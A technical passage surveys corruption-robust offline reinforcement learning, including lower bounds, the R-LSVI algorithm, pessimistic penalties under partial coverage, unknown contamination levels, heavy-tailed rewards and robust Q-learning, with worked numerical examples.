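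The two tasks work as before. In both, a self-loop b in one of the bottom states gives a reward of 1 with probability SAε/2. In task 2, the least-sampled pair also gives a reward of 1, with probability SAε. Since ν gives this pair a probability of at most 1/(SA), erasing all its rewards requires changing at most a fraction ε of the records on average. If the tree has L levels, every policy falls short of the optimal value by at least (H−L)SAε/4 in one of the two tasks, which is of order dHε.

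As in other two-point arguments, the number of records the adversary must change can exceed the budget by chance. The published proof shows that the adversary can make the tasks look alike with probability at least 1/4. With probability at least 1/2, the least-sampled pair has no more records than expected, and if so, the number of rewards among them is within the budget with probability at least 1/2.

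This leaves out the chance that the learner guesses right. With that chance included, the argument as printed guarantees a failure probability of only 1/8. Counting the rewards in a single step restores the 1/4. Each of the N records independently has probability at most ε of being a rewarded record of the least-sampled pair, so if εN is a whole number, the number of such records is within the budget with probability at least 1/2.

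Another step needs repair. The proof takes the least-sampled of all pairs, which could be a move to a child state. A policy can't go back up the tree, so it can collect the reward for such a move only once per episode.

For example, consider a tree with four actions and seven states on three levels, so d = 28, with H = 20 and ε = 0.01. Six of the 28 pairs are moves to a child and 22 are self-loops. A learner who chooses ν can sample the six moves slightly less often than the rest. The least-sampled pair is then a move, which gives an average reward of 0.28 only once. Action b gives an average reward of 0.14 at each of 18 steps, or 2.52 in total. Going to b is the best policy in both tasks, so a learner that confuses the tasks loses no reward, and the two-point argument fails.

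The lower bound still holds if a′ is instead the least-sampled self-loop. Every state except the first has exactly one move leading into it, so only S−1 of the SA pairs are moves to a child. In the example, the least-sampled self-loop has at most 1/22 of the data, and the adversary can hide a reward of 0.22 instead of 0.28. Every learner then loses at least 0.99 in one of the tasks. The tree needs at least four actions per state, so this change lowers the bound by at most a quarter.

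The 2021 preprint by Zhang and colleagues and the version published at AISTATS in 2022 contain the same proof, without either correction. The corrections come from checking the argument and are not published results. The later proof in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem with child moves in much the same way. It adapts the tree and chooses a′ only from the bottom level, where every action is a self-loop.

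### The contrast with robust mean estimation

The factor d appears because each record gives the learner less information than a sample from a d-dimensional Gaussian gives about its mean. That mean can be estimated with an error of order ε, whatever d is.

Suppose a hospital takes 20 measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, from each of 10,000 patients, and 100 of the patient records (1%) are false. Then 1% of the values for each measurement are false. Now suppose the hospital instead gives each patient one of 20 treatments, with 500 patients per treatment, and records only whether it worked. If all 100 false records concern the same treatment, 20% of the data on that treatment are false.

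Each record in the first file carries information about all 20 unknown numbers, while each record in the second carries information about only one. Zhang and colleagues call this a "multi-task learning" effect, since a single dataset is used for d separate estimates and the adversary can use all its contaminated records against one of them.

They draw the same contrast with robust supervised learning, where a system learns to predict outputs from examples and is usually judged by its average prediction error over the distribution that produced the data. In the twenty-action example, the learner is wrong by 0.2 about a′ in task 2, but a′ makes up only 5% of the data, so the average error is 0.01, the same as ε. But a policy can take one action every time, however rare that action is in the data, so a small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. A policy that always takes b instead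 of a′ loses 0.1 at every step.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the adversary can carry out this attack without seeing the data. Knowing ν is enough, because ν determines which pair is likely to have the fewest records. A Huber adversary can also do it without removing genuine records, by adding false ones and labeling them all as records of a′. With uniform sampling in the twenty-action example, genuine records of a′ make up 4.95% of the dataset and false ones can make up another 1%, which is enough to hide a difference of 0.01/0.0495, or about 0.2.

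The adversary does need to be able to choose which action the false records concern. Without this ability, the factor d would disappear, just as the floor didn't grow with the number of arms in the contaminated bandits that Altschuler and colleagues studied.

### Robust least-squares value iteration

To get an upper bound, Zhang and colleagues analyse an algorithm called robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI). It works backward from the last step of the episode, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterward.

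1. Split the dataset at random into H equal parts, one for each step. Set the value of every state after the last step to 0.
2. Starting with step H, take each transition in that step's part and add the recorded reward to the estimated value of the recorded next state. This sum is the target.
3. Fit a linear function of the features to the targets, using a regression method that tolerates contamination.
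4. If the data cover some pairs poorly, subtract a penalty for those pairs. Restrict the estimates to the range of returns that are possible from this step on.
5. In each state, let the policy take the action with the highest estimate, and use that estimate as the state's value when fitting the step before.

The split ensures that the values in the targets come from different records than those used in the regression. Zhang and colleagues say the split serves the analysis and isn't needed in practice. In the twenty-action example, the average reward in the data is 0.1 for b and 0 for every other action, so R-LSVI takes b at every step. This is right in task 1 and loses 2 in task 2.

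The regression's accuracy depends on how evenly the data cover the features. Uniform coverage ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data, and it measures how much information the data contain about the direction they cover least. In a table, the eigenvalues are the sampling probabilities of the pairs, so ξ is the fraction of the data that comes from the least-sampled pair. The adversary can therefore falsify a fraction ε/ξ of that pair's records, which is 20% in the example.

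Zhang and colleagues assume a regression method whose error in the fitted weights is at most of order γε/ξ, plus sampling error, where γ is the size of the noise in the targets. They note that ordinary least squares meets this bound if all rewards, including the false ones, lie between 0 and 1.

This is consistent with the online attack in which one false episode in 100 moved the predictions by about √ε/2. In that attack, the genuine feature was always 0.1, so ξ was 0.1², or 0.01, the same as ε. The bound gives no useful guarantee when ε/ξ is 1. With a much smaller ε, the same attack would shift the slope by about ε/ξ, so the damage would be linear in ε.

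With no penalty in step 4, Theorem 3.2 bounds the suboptimality of R-LSVI, up to constants and logarithms, by

√((σ+H)²H³ · poly(d) / (ξ²N)) + (σ+H)H²ε/ξ,

where σ is the size of the noise in the rewards and poly(d) is some power of d. Only the first term vanishes as N grows. If the regression method doesn't need to know ε or ξ, neither does R-LSVI. (With partial coverage, the penalty does depend on ε.)

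The d eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of φ, which is at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d. When coverage is as good as possible, ξ is about 1/d, and for constant σ the second term is of order H³dε, which matches the lower bound in d and ε. The factor d remains however carefully the data is collected, because the theorem's lower bound applies to every ν, including the one with the best coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes the known lower bounds linear in ε as holding under uniform coverage.

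The two bounds still differ by a factor of H². In the twenty-action example, the lower bound is 1 and the upper bound, with all hidden constants set to 1, is 1,600. The upper bound drops below 20, the most any policy can earn in this task, only when ε is under 1/8,000. Zhang and colleagues remark that the bound is meaningful only if ε is at most ξ, but once the factors of H are included, ε must be below about ξ/H².

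Later work has nevertheless built on R-LSVI. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), for example, uses it as a component when the data are people's preferences between trajectories.

### How many factors of H are necessary

The upper bound uses a standard lemma that the learned policy's suboptimality is at most 2H times the largest fitting error at any one step. One factor of H arises because errors can add up over H steps. Another arises because a false next state can move a target by up to H, since the target includes the value of all later steps. A false reward between 0 and 1 moves the target by at most 1.

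Multiplying these gives H(σ+H)ε/ξ, which has one factor of H fewer than the bound in Theorem 3.2. The theorem's extra factor seems unnecessary, because R-LSVI splits the data at random after the adversary has acted, so in a large dataset the false share of every part is close to ε. The factor would be needed if the adversary could put all its false records in one part, where they would make up a share Hε. Without it, the upper bound would fall to order dH²ε when coverage is best.

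The lower bound can also be improved, because the proof of Theorem 3.1 uses only false rewards. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until it stops for good, and 0 after that. There are again 20 actions and 20 steps, but ε is only 0.0005. Action b stops the machine with probability 0.5% at each step. Action a′ never stops it in task 1 and stops it with probability 1% at each step in task 2. All the other actions stop it immediately.

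Action a′ has at most 1/20 of the records, and in task 2 about 1% of these show the machine stopping. The adversary rewrites the next state in those records, which changes at most about 0.05% of the dataset. The two tasks now look the same, and a′ appears perfectly safe.

| Policy | Expected return in task 1 | Expected return in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a′ | 20.00 | 18.21 |
| Always b | 19.08 | 19.08 |

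At the last step, every action gives a reward of 1 while the machine runs, so R-LSVI would rate them all equally. One step earlier, it would estimate 2 for a′ and 1.995 for b, because b has a 0.5% chance of losing the final reward. It would therefore choose a′ at that step and, by the same reasoning, at all earlier ones. This policy is the best in task 1 but loses about 0.87 in task 2.

However a learner mixes a′ and b, its losses in the two tasks sum to at least 0.87, so it loses at least 0.43 in one of them. At the same ε, the construction with false rewards guarantees a loss of only dHε/4 = 0.05.

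The damage is larger because each wrong choice risks all the remaining rewards. The adversary can hide a difference of Aε/2 between the stopping probabilities of a′ and b. Over H steps, this adds about HAε/2 to the probability that the machine stops at some point, and a stop forfeits half the episode's reward on average. A wrong choice therefore loses about AεH²/4 when HAε is small. For larger ε, the loss levels off because no policy can lose more than H.

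If both calculations are right, the floor with the best possible coverage is of order dH²ε for small ε, and neither dHε nor dH³ε is the correct rate when the adversary can falsify next states. The offline paper contains neither calculation, and its 2021 version lists the mismatch in H as an open problem.

A published bound by Ye and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their algorithm gives less weight to records in directions where the data are sparse. For linear MDPs with good coverage, corruption adds a term of order dζ/n to their bound, with a matching lower bound, where n is the number of trajectories and ζ is the total amount by which corruption moves the expected targets. The bound doesn't show the dependence on H because they scale rewards so that a whole episode earns at most 1.

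Multiplying the bound by H converts it to rewards of up to 1 per step. If a share ε of the nH transitions has false rewards, each false reward moves its target by at most 1/H in the bound's original units, so ζ is at most εn and the converted bound is dHε, the rate in Theorem 3.1. False next states can move each target by up to 1, so ζ can reach εnH and the converted bound becomes dH²ε.

A comparison table in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) lists H³ for both earlier papers under uniform coverage, one factor of H more than this conversion gives for Ye and colleagues. But the conversion doesn't settle the question for the replacement model. Ye and colleagues' adversary corrupts records during data collection, so a false next state also changes which data come afterward, and their algorithm has to know ζ in advance.

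## Partial coverage and an unknown contamination level

The error bound for robust value iteration under uniform coverage has ξ in the denominator, so it is infinite if a single action is missing from the data. Most real datasets have such gaps. A hospital's records, for example, show what its doctors usually do, and many possible treatments never appear in them. An algorithm cannot learn whether a missing treatment is the best one, but it can still aim to do as well as any policy the data cover.

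### Subtracting a penalty where data are thin

Offline algorithms usually use pessimism to achieve this aim. They subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, with a larger penalty when there is less data, and choose the action with the highest remaining value. With clean data, the penalty only has to allow for sampling error, which is of order 1/√n for an action with n records.

Contamination makes that penalty far too small. Suppose a dataset has a million one-step records with rewards of 0 or 1, and an adversary controls 1% of them. Action b has half of the records and an average reward of 0.6. Action c has 20,000 records and an average reward of 0.2. The adversary changes 10,000 of c's failures into successes, which raises c's average to 0.7. A penalty of 1/√n lowers that by only 0.007, so the learner picks c, whose true average reward is 0.4 below b's.

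If an action makes up a share m of the file, false records can move its average by at most ε/m, which is 0.5 for c and 0.02 for b. The learner subtracts this amount from each action's average as a penalty, leaving 0.2 for c and 0.58 for b, so it picks b. Unlike the penalty for sampling error, this penalty doesn't shrink as the file grows.

When every penalty is at least as large as the error it guards against, the algorithm never overestimates the value of its own policy. It also never underestimates a comparison policy by more than twice the penalties that policy would incur in an episode. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the loss relative to any comparison policy by twice the expected sum of those penalties. Thin data in places that the comparison policy doesn't visit don't increase this bound.

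The relative condition number κ measures how well the data cover the places it does visit. Let Σ̃ be the average of φφᵀ over the state-action pairs that the comparison policy visits, and Σ the same average over the clean data distribution. Then κ is the largest value of

wᵀΣ̃w / wᵀΣw

over all vectors w. In a table, this is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a pair and how often the data contain it. A policy that always takes an action with half of the records has κ = 2, even if other actions have no records at all and ξ is 0.

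### The penalty and bound in Theorem 3.3

For linear MDPs, Theorem 3.3 of the offline paper gives R-LSVI a penalty that, for large N and up to constants and logarithms, is

(σ + H + H√d) · √ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is 3/5 of the average φφᵀ in the contaminated data plus (ε+λ) times the identity matrix. The small number λ goes to zero as N grows.

The contamination level ε appears both as the factor √ε and inside Λ. The factor √ε allows for false targets in the regression. Λ includes ε because the adversary can also rewrite states and actions, which changes how well the data seem to cover each direction. By removing genuine records, the adversary could make good coverage look poor and so inflate the penalty on the comparison policy. Removing a share ε of the records lowers the average φφᵀ by at most ε in any direction, so adding ε back offsets the loss.

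With this penalty, the suboptimality relative to a comparison policy has a sampling term that vanishes as N grows and a contamination term of order

((σ+H)H + H²√d) · √(dκε).

The factors of H come from the number of steps and the size of the targets, as they do under uniform coverage. For constant σ, the largest term is H²√d·√(dκε), or dH²√(κε). The extra √d comes from assuming that the unknown weights can have length up to H√d. If their length were at most of order H, the term would be H²√(dκε). Tran and colleagues list the term as H³√(dκε) in their comparison table, but the theorem has only two factors of H.

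The guarantee holds for every comparison policy at once, and the algorithm doesn't need κ as an input. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the bound may still be useful for a slightly worse policy that they cover well.

But like the bound under uniform coverage, this one is loose at realistic contamination levels. In the earlier task with one state, 20 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.01, suppose action b has half of the records. For the policy that always takes b, dH²√(κε) is about 1,131, although no policy can earn more than 20. The bound drops below 20 only when ε is under about one in 320,000. A learner who knew that the task had a single state could use the simple penalty ε/m, which is 0.02 for b, and would lose at most 2 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.8 relative to always taking b.

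### Two penalties compared

The simple penalty is a special case of one that Lykouris and colleagues used in their 2019 online algorithm. Leaving out constants, Zhang and colleagues compare that penalty, Hε√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ), with their own, H√ε√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). In a table, where ν is the share of the data that a state-action pair receives, the linear penalty is Hε/ν and the square-root penalty is H√(ε/ν). For H = 1 and ε = 0.01 they are:

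| Share of the data | Linear penalty | Square-root penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 4% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The linear penalty is smaller whenever ν is above ε. Below that, both penalties exceed the largest possible reward, so the difference doesn't matter.

In the tabular setting, a learner that knows ε can therefore do better than √ε even with partial coverage. It can use the penalty Hε/m, capped at H, where m is a state-action pair's observed share of the data. The adversary can reduce a pair's clean share ν by at most ε, so the capped penalty is at most 2Hε/ν. In the limit of infinite data, summing the penalties gives a loss of at most 4kκH²ε, where k is the number of pairs that the comparison policy visits. This bound is linear in ε and follows directly from the bound on pessimistic algorithms, but the offline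 paper doesn't include it.

With general features, the linear penalty can become very large. Both penalties bound how far false targets can shift a least-squares prediction. The linear penalty covers the case where every false record has a feature vector of length 1 pointing in the most damaging direction. The square-root penalty accounts for how rare such records must be if the data barely cover that direction.

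Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation that has N = 10⁶ records, ε = 0.01, H = 1 and features drawn from a truncated Gaussian in three dimensions. Two eigenvalues of the feature covariance stay at 1 while the third shrinks toward zero. The adversary can change rewards and next states but not features. When coverage is good, the linear penalty is only slightly above the largest error the adversary can cause. As the third eigenvalue shrinks, the linear penalty grows rapidly and would level off only at a value proportional to N, so a larger dataset could increase it. The square-root penalty is looser when coverage is good, but both it and the largest possible error stay bounded as coverage worsens.

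Neither penalty is tight in this simulation. For untruncated Gaussian features, a direct calculation shows that the largest possible error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), however small the third eigenvalue is. With matching constants, the square-root penalty is about 3.5 times that error at ε = 0.01 and about 24 times at ε = 0.0001.

Getting close to the smaller error may take much more data. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) studies robust regression with Gaussian features, for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages. An efficient algorithm of this kind needs roughly d² samples to get below an error of order √(εκ), where κ is the condition number of the feature covariance itself and doesn't involve a comparison policy. This sample requirement doesn't raise the floor, which assumes unlimited data.

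### Whether √ε is necessary

Zhang and colleagues left open whether some algorithm could replace √ε with ε under partial coverage, and suggested that this would probably require a tighter penalty. For general linear features, however, a small example shows that no penalty can achieve this if the bound depends only on d, H and κ.

Suppose the benefit of a drug is proportional to the dose. A full dose either always works or never works, so a tenth of a dose works for either 10% of patients or none. In the hospital's records, 1% of patients are emergency patients who received a full dose, and the other 99% are ordinary patients who received a standard treatment that works 5% of the time. The hospital must now choose between the standard treatment and a tenth of a dose for ordinary patients.

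If the drug works, an adversary with ε = 0.01 can rewrite every full-dose success as a failure. (If the full-dose share is just under 1% and the file is large, the adversary almost surely has enough false records to do this.) The file then looks the same as it would if the drug were useless. A wrong choice loses 0.05 per patient in either case, so every learner loses at least 0.025 per patient on average in one of the two.

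But by the measure κ, the data cover the small dose well. The average squared dose in the file is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, and the squared dose under the new policy is 0.1² = 0.01, so κ is 1 for the small dose. For the standard treatment, κ is about 1.01. The task has a single step and two features, one for the dose and one for the standard treatment. For other values of ε, setting the small dose to √ε and the standard treatment's success rate to √ε/2 gives a loss of at least √ε/4. At ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.0025, or 25 times ε.

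This can't happen in the tabular case, because every feature vector has length 1 and one action's records give no information about another's reward. In this example, a few records with large features provide all the information about an action with a small feature. The example agrees with the √ε in Theorem 3.3, but it isn't a published result.

Later papers give linear rates under further conditions. Ye and colleagues' bound multiplies the linear corruption term by a coefficient for how well the data cover the best policy. They bound this coefficient only for a "well-explored" dataset, which for linear MDPs amounts to uniform coverage. In the drug example, their weighting gives full-dose records so little influence that the coefficient grows like 1/√ε, so the corruption term is of order ε × 1/√ε = √ε.

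*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that the data cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single player. If this holds only for the clean data, the paper's bound is of order H²d^(3/2)√ε. With an additional assumption about the features, the bound becomes H²d³ε, which is linear in ε but grows much faster with d.

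They also give a bound of H²dε when the coverage condition holds for the contaminated data and the adversary leaves states and actions unchanged. The drug example casts doubt on this rate for an adversary who chooses which rewards to falsify, because that adversary can target the full-dose records. If false rewards occur at random, only about 1% of the full-dose records are false and the problem disappears. The bound relies on a regression method from Chen, Koehler and colleagues' work on Huber contamination, which is random in this sense.

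In 2026, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* still gave √ε as the rate earlier work had achieved under weaker coverage. Tran and colleagues' new bounds for partial coverage also depend on √ε, or on ε^(1/4) with a more efficient regression method.

### When the learner doesn't know ε

The penalty in Theorem 3.3 depends on ε, which the learner may not know. Theorem 3.4 shows that not knowing ε limits what the learner can guarantee. If an algorithm's suboptimality goes to zero on every clean dataset as N grows, then for every ε up to 1/2 there is a task and an adversary for which its suboptimality is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4, even though the data cover the best policy well.

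The proof uses a single decision between two actions. With ε = 0.05, the rare action makes up 5% of the records and the common action the other 95%. The common action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

In the clean task, the rare action always gives a reward of 1. In the contaminated task, it always gives 0, and the adversary changes all these zeros to ones. With 10,000 records, this takes about 500 changes, which is the whole budget. The two datasets then look the same, with a reward of 1 in every record of the rare action.

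An algorithm with vanishing error on clean data must take the rare action when given a large file like this. In the contaminated task, that action earns 0, while the best policy, which takes the common action, earns 1/2. The common action's κ is only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

The probability in the theorem is only 1/4 because the adversary needs its whole budget on average, as in the other lower bounds. If the rare action made up slightly less than 5% of a large file, the adversary would almost always succeed.

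Knowing ε wouldn't help the learner tell the two tasks apart. The two-point argument shows that every learner loses at least 1/4 on average in one of them. With ε = 0.05, a pessimistic learner subtracts 1 from the rare action's average and about 0.05 from the common action's, so it takes the common action. That choice is right in the contaminated task but loses 1/2 in the clean one.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.3. The best policy in the clean task has a κ of 20, so κε is 1 at ε = 0.05 and the theorem gives no guarantee. A learner that knows ε can accept failure where coverage is poor in order to do well where coverage is good. This choice isn't available if the learner's error must vanish on every clean task, because in some of those tasks the best action is rare in the data.

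The demand also matters because κ is unknown. Suppose the learner is given that the best action has at least a quarter of the clean data, so κ is at most 4. Without using ε, it can discard every action with less than 12.5% of the records and choose the remaining action with the highest average reward. Its error vanishes on clean data. If an adversary falsifies 1% of the records, the chosen action's average is off by at most 0.08 and the best action's by at most about 0.04, so the learner loses at most about 0.12. This argument covers only tasks with a single decision, but it shows that not knowing ε isn't enough by itself to cause the failure.

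### What the learner can still do

Theorem 3.3 still applies if a known upper bound replaces ε in both the penalty and the guarantee, but the learner is then too cautious when the data are cleaner than the bound allows. Suppose a clean file has one action with 20% of the records and an average reward of 0.65, and another with 80% and an average of 0.5. A learner that allows for 5% contamination subtracts 0.25 from the first average and about 0.06 from the second, so it takes the worse action and loses 0.15, however long the file is. Underestimating ε can be worse. If the learner in the two-action example allows for 1% contamination when the true level is 5%, it takes the rare action and loses 1/2.

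Ye and colleagues suggest a setting for their algorithm that depends only on the number of trajectories n. This setting keeps the error at the order expected for clean data as long as the total corruption is at most of order √n. Corruption of that order is a share of the data that shrinks to zero as n grows, so the suggestion is compatible with Theorem 3.4. They leave robustness to an unknown corruption level as an open problem.

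Under uniform coverage, R-LSVI does not require ε as an input. Zhang and colleagues present Theorem 3.4 as an impossibility "without full coverage", yet their two-action example has uniform coverage, with ξ = 0.05. The bound for uniform coverage is of order ε/ξ, which is 1 here, so a loss of 1/2 is consistent with it. Without being given ε, no algorithm can achieve both vanishing error on all clean data and a guarantee under contamination that depends only on κ. If the rare action had 25% of the data instead, a learner that compared averages would lose at most 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and nothing in the limit if the data were clean.

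A learner that can try the rare action can fix the coverage itself. Suppose it tries both actions equally often, and an adversary falsifies 5% of all trials, choosing only trials of the rare action. This moves the rare action's average by at most 0.1. If the action never pays, its average is at most 0.1, well under the common action's 0.5. If it always pays and the data are clean, its average is 1. The learner chooses correctly in both tasks without knowing ε. This defense weakens with many actions, as it did for the online learner with 100 treatments.

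## Heavy-tailed rewards: a floor of order √ε

Most of the examples so far have used rewards between 0 and 1. A learner who knows this range can ignore any reward outside it, so each false record is wrong by at most 1, and a fraction ε of false records moves an average by at most about ε. Other rewards have no such limit. A treatment may add years to a few patients' lives and nothing to the rest, so a learner can't easily tell whether a few enormous rewards are genuine. The floor then depends on how often genuine rewards can be extreme.

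### Ten extra years for one patient in a hundred

Suppose a hospital measures a drug by the extra years of life it gives. In task 1 the drug does nothing. In task 2 it gives ten extra years to 1% of patients and nothing to the others, an average of 0.1 years. An adversary controls 1% of the records under the Huber model. It makes 99% of its false records show ten extra years in task 1, and all of them show zero in task 2. In both tasks, 0.99% of the records then show ten years and the rest show zero, so the two-point argument applies.

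In general, compare a reward that is always 0 with one that equals σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Their total variation distance is ε, which is within the Huber limit of ε/(1−ε). The second reward has variance σ²(1−ε), just under σ², and its mean is

ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε.

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this difference in means is the 0.1 years in the drug example. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the means could differ by at most 0.01 at the same distance. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) uses the same kind of rare, large value to prove a lower bound for mean estimation.

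To turn this into a policy loss, suppose another treatment reliably adds 0.05 years. The hospital should use that treatment in task 1 and the drug in task 2, and the wrong choice in either task loses 0.05 years per patient. Randomising can at most halve the worst-case loss, so every learner loses at least 0.025 years per patient, or σ√ε/4, in one of the tasks.

The adversary can't do much better than this. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of genuine rewards lie more than σ/√ε from their mean, so a learner can clip more distant rewards to about that distance. The false rewards then shift the average by at most about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. Clipping the genuine extremes adds an error of about the same size, because a fraction ε of a distribution with variance σ² can shift its mean by at most σ√ε. When the learner knows only the variance, the floor for a single mean is therefore of order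 σ√ε.

### Lighter tails

If genuine rewards are known to have lighter tails, the adversary can cause less error. The table gives the difference in means between two reward distributions at total variation distance ε, scaled so that σ = 1.

| What the learner knows about genuine rewards | Difference in means | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lie between 0 and 1 | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
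| They follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 | about 2.5ε | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| Their average fourth power is at most 1 | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Their variance is at most 1 | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The third row uses the same construction as the drug example, with a smaller rare reward. A reward of ε^(−1/4) with probability ε has an average fourth power of 1 and a mean of ε^(3/4). *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) gives ε^(3/4) as the optimal rate in this case, but the filtering algorithm it analyses is only guaranteed to reach √ε. A learner may therefore need a different algorithm to benefit from lighter tails.

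When the noise is only approximately normal, the rate gains a small factor of √(log(1/ε)). *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) moves a fraction ε of a standard normal distribution's mass to the point √(log(1/ε)), which shifts the mean by ε√(log(1/ε)) and barely changes the variance. Even at ε = 10⁻⁶, this shift is only 3.7ε.

With heavy-tailed rewards, no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε, because the data don't contain the information needed to do better. The √ε in the online bound for natural policy gradient (NPG) is different, since other algorithms avoid it in the tabular setting. Filtered Policy Gradient allows heavy-tailed genuine rewards, so its rate of ε^(1/4) should be compared with the lower bound of order √ε, which is one square root away, rather than with ε, which is two.

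### Q-learning and what false rewards do to it

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study heavy-tailed rewards over many steps. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates Q*(s,a), the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. These values satisfy

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max Q*(s′,a′)],

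where R(s,a) is the mean reward, s′ is the random next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator, which turns any table of values into a new one. Q* is the only table that it leaves unchanged.

The learner doesn't know R or the transition probabilities, so it uses one observed transition at a time. After receiving reward r and reaching s′, it updates the entry for the pair it has just visited:

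Q(s,a) ← (1−η)Q(s,a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)],

where η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, γ = 0.9, a current entry of 5, a reward of 1 and a best next value of 6, the entry becomes 5.14. If an adversary reports a reward of 1,000 instead, it becomes about 105.

In the asynchronous setting, the learner follows one trajectory and updates only the state-action pair it visits at each step. A fixed policy chooses the actions and must keep visiting every pair. In the easier synchronous setting, a simulator supplies a fresh reward and next state for every pair in every round.

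Contamination follows the Huber model, applied to the reward at each step. The adversary can set a false reward to any number, and it knows the history and the current state-action pair when it chooses. The states, actions and next states remain genuine. Genuine rewards need only have a bounded mean and a finite variance.

Ordinary Q-learning has no protection against this. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) shows that it converges to the correct values for the average of the genuine and false rewards. In the paper's example, one action in the first state always gives a genuine reward of d and the other always gives −d. With d = 1 and ε = 0.01, false rewards of −299 for the good action and 299 for the bad one change the average rewards to −2 and 2, so the learner prefers the bad action. The adversary can make the error arbitrarily large by reporting larger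 numbers.

The floor does not cause this failure. The genuine rewards in the example never vary, so the median of each action's rewards would give the right answer despite the false 1%.

### A robust estimate of the Bellman operator

In its update, the robust algorithm replaces the latest observed reward with an estimate of R(s,a) from all the rewards seen so far for that pair. The rest of the update is unchanged because the next state is not contaminated.

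The estimate is a trimmed mean. The algorithm splits the pair's rewards into two halves and uses one half to find a low and a high cutoff. In the other half, it moves every value outside the cutoffs to the nearer cutoff, then takes the average. With enough records, the error of this average is at most of order σ√ε, plus sampling error.

That guarantee holds only with high probability, and when it fails, the estimate could be wrong by any amount. The algorithm therefore replaces an estimate with 0 if it exceeds the largest plausible mean reward plus the expected estimation error. It also uses 0 during an initial period, when some pairs may have too few records. Without the threshold, one bad estimate could put a huge value in the table, and later updates would spread it to other states.

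Setting the threshold requires bounds on the means and variances of the genuine rewards. A second version of the algorithm avoids this by letting the threshold grow like t^p, for a fixed whole number p, so that it eventually exceeds the true bound. With p = 5, it passes 1,000 by the fourth step. A growing threshold also allows larger errors in the table, which would make the usual concentration inequality useless. Maity and Mitra instead use an inequality for quantities that always satisfy a loose bound and nearly always satisfy a tight one.

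Both versions still need ε, or an upper bound on it, and the share of steps spent on the least-visited pair. In the tabular setting, this share is the uniform coverage ξ. The algorithm must also store every reward it has observed.

### The finite-time bound

After T steps, the largest error in the table is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, at most

σ/(ξ^(3/2)(1−γ)^(5/2)√T) + σ√ε/(ξ(1−γ)),

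plus a starting error that falls like 1/T. (In the version with known bounds, σ here stands for the larger of the bounds on the mean reward and the standard deviation.) The first term matches earlier bounds for Q-learning on clean data in its dependence on T and γ. The size of the false rewards appears in neither term.

This bound first assumes that the states are independent draws from their long-run distribution. On a real trajectory, successive states depend on each other, so the algorithm keeps only one step in every τ, where τ is roughly the number of steps until the state is nearly independent of the starting state. This multiplies the first term by √τ and leaves the contamination term unchanged.

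Suppose a task has 20 equally visited pairs, γ = 0.95, σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and mean rewards between −1 and 1. With constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the first term drops below the second after about 16 million steps. The second term is then 40, although the true values all lie between −20 and 20. With the constant of about 100 that Maity and Mitra use in their experiments, the second term is 4,000.

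In simulations on small standard tasks, including FrozenLake and Taxi, ordinary Q-learning made large errors and the robust versions settled near the true values. The robust versions can evidently do far better than the bound, but the simulations don't test the bound's dependence on ε or ξ.

The range of ε needs a correction too. The paper allows any ε below 1/2, but its trimmed mean sets the cutoffs at least a fraction 12ε in from each end of the data, so they meet by ε = 1/24. Another estimator could handle larger ε, but no fixed constant would work all the way to 1/2, because the difference in means that an adversary can hide grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* shows this in the replacement model with a pair of distributions whose variances are close to 1 and whose means are 1/√(1−2ε) apart.

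### What the lower bound matches

"Near-optimal" in the paper's title refers to a lower bound of order σ√ε/(1−γ) on the error in Q*. The bound holds with probability at least 1/4 for every estimator and any amount of data. The proof uses two tasks, each with one state and one action. In task 1, the genuine reward is σ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1−ε)) and 0 otherwise. Task 2 is the same, except that the nonzero reward is −σ/√ε.

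With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, these are rewards of 10 in one task and −10 in the other, each in about 0.25% of steps. The adversary adds false rewards of both signs so that in both tasks the learner sees 10 in 0.5% of steps, −10 in 0.5% and 0 in the rest. The true mean rewards are about 0.025 and −0.025. At γ = 0.95, the true values are about 0.5 and −0.5, and no single estimate can be close to both.

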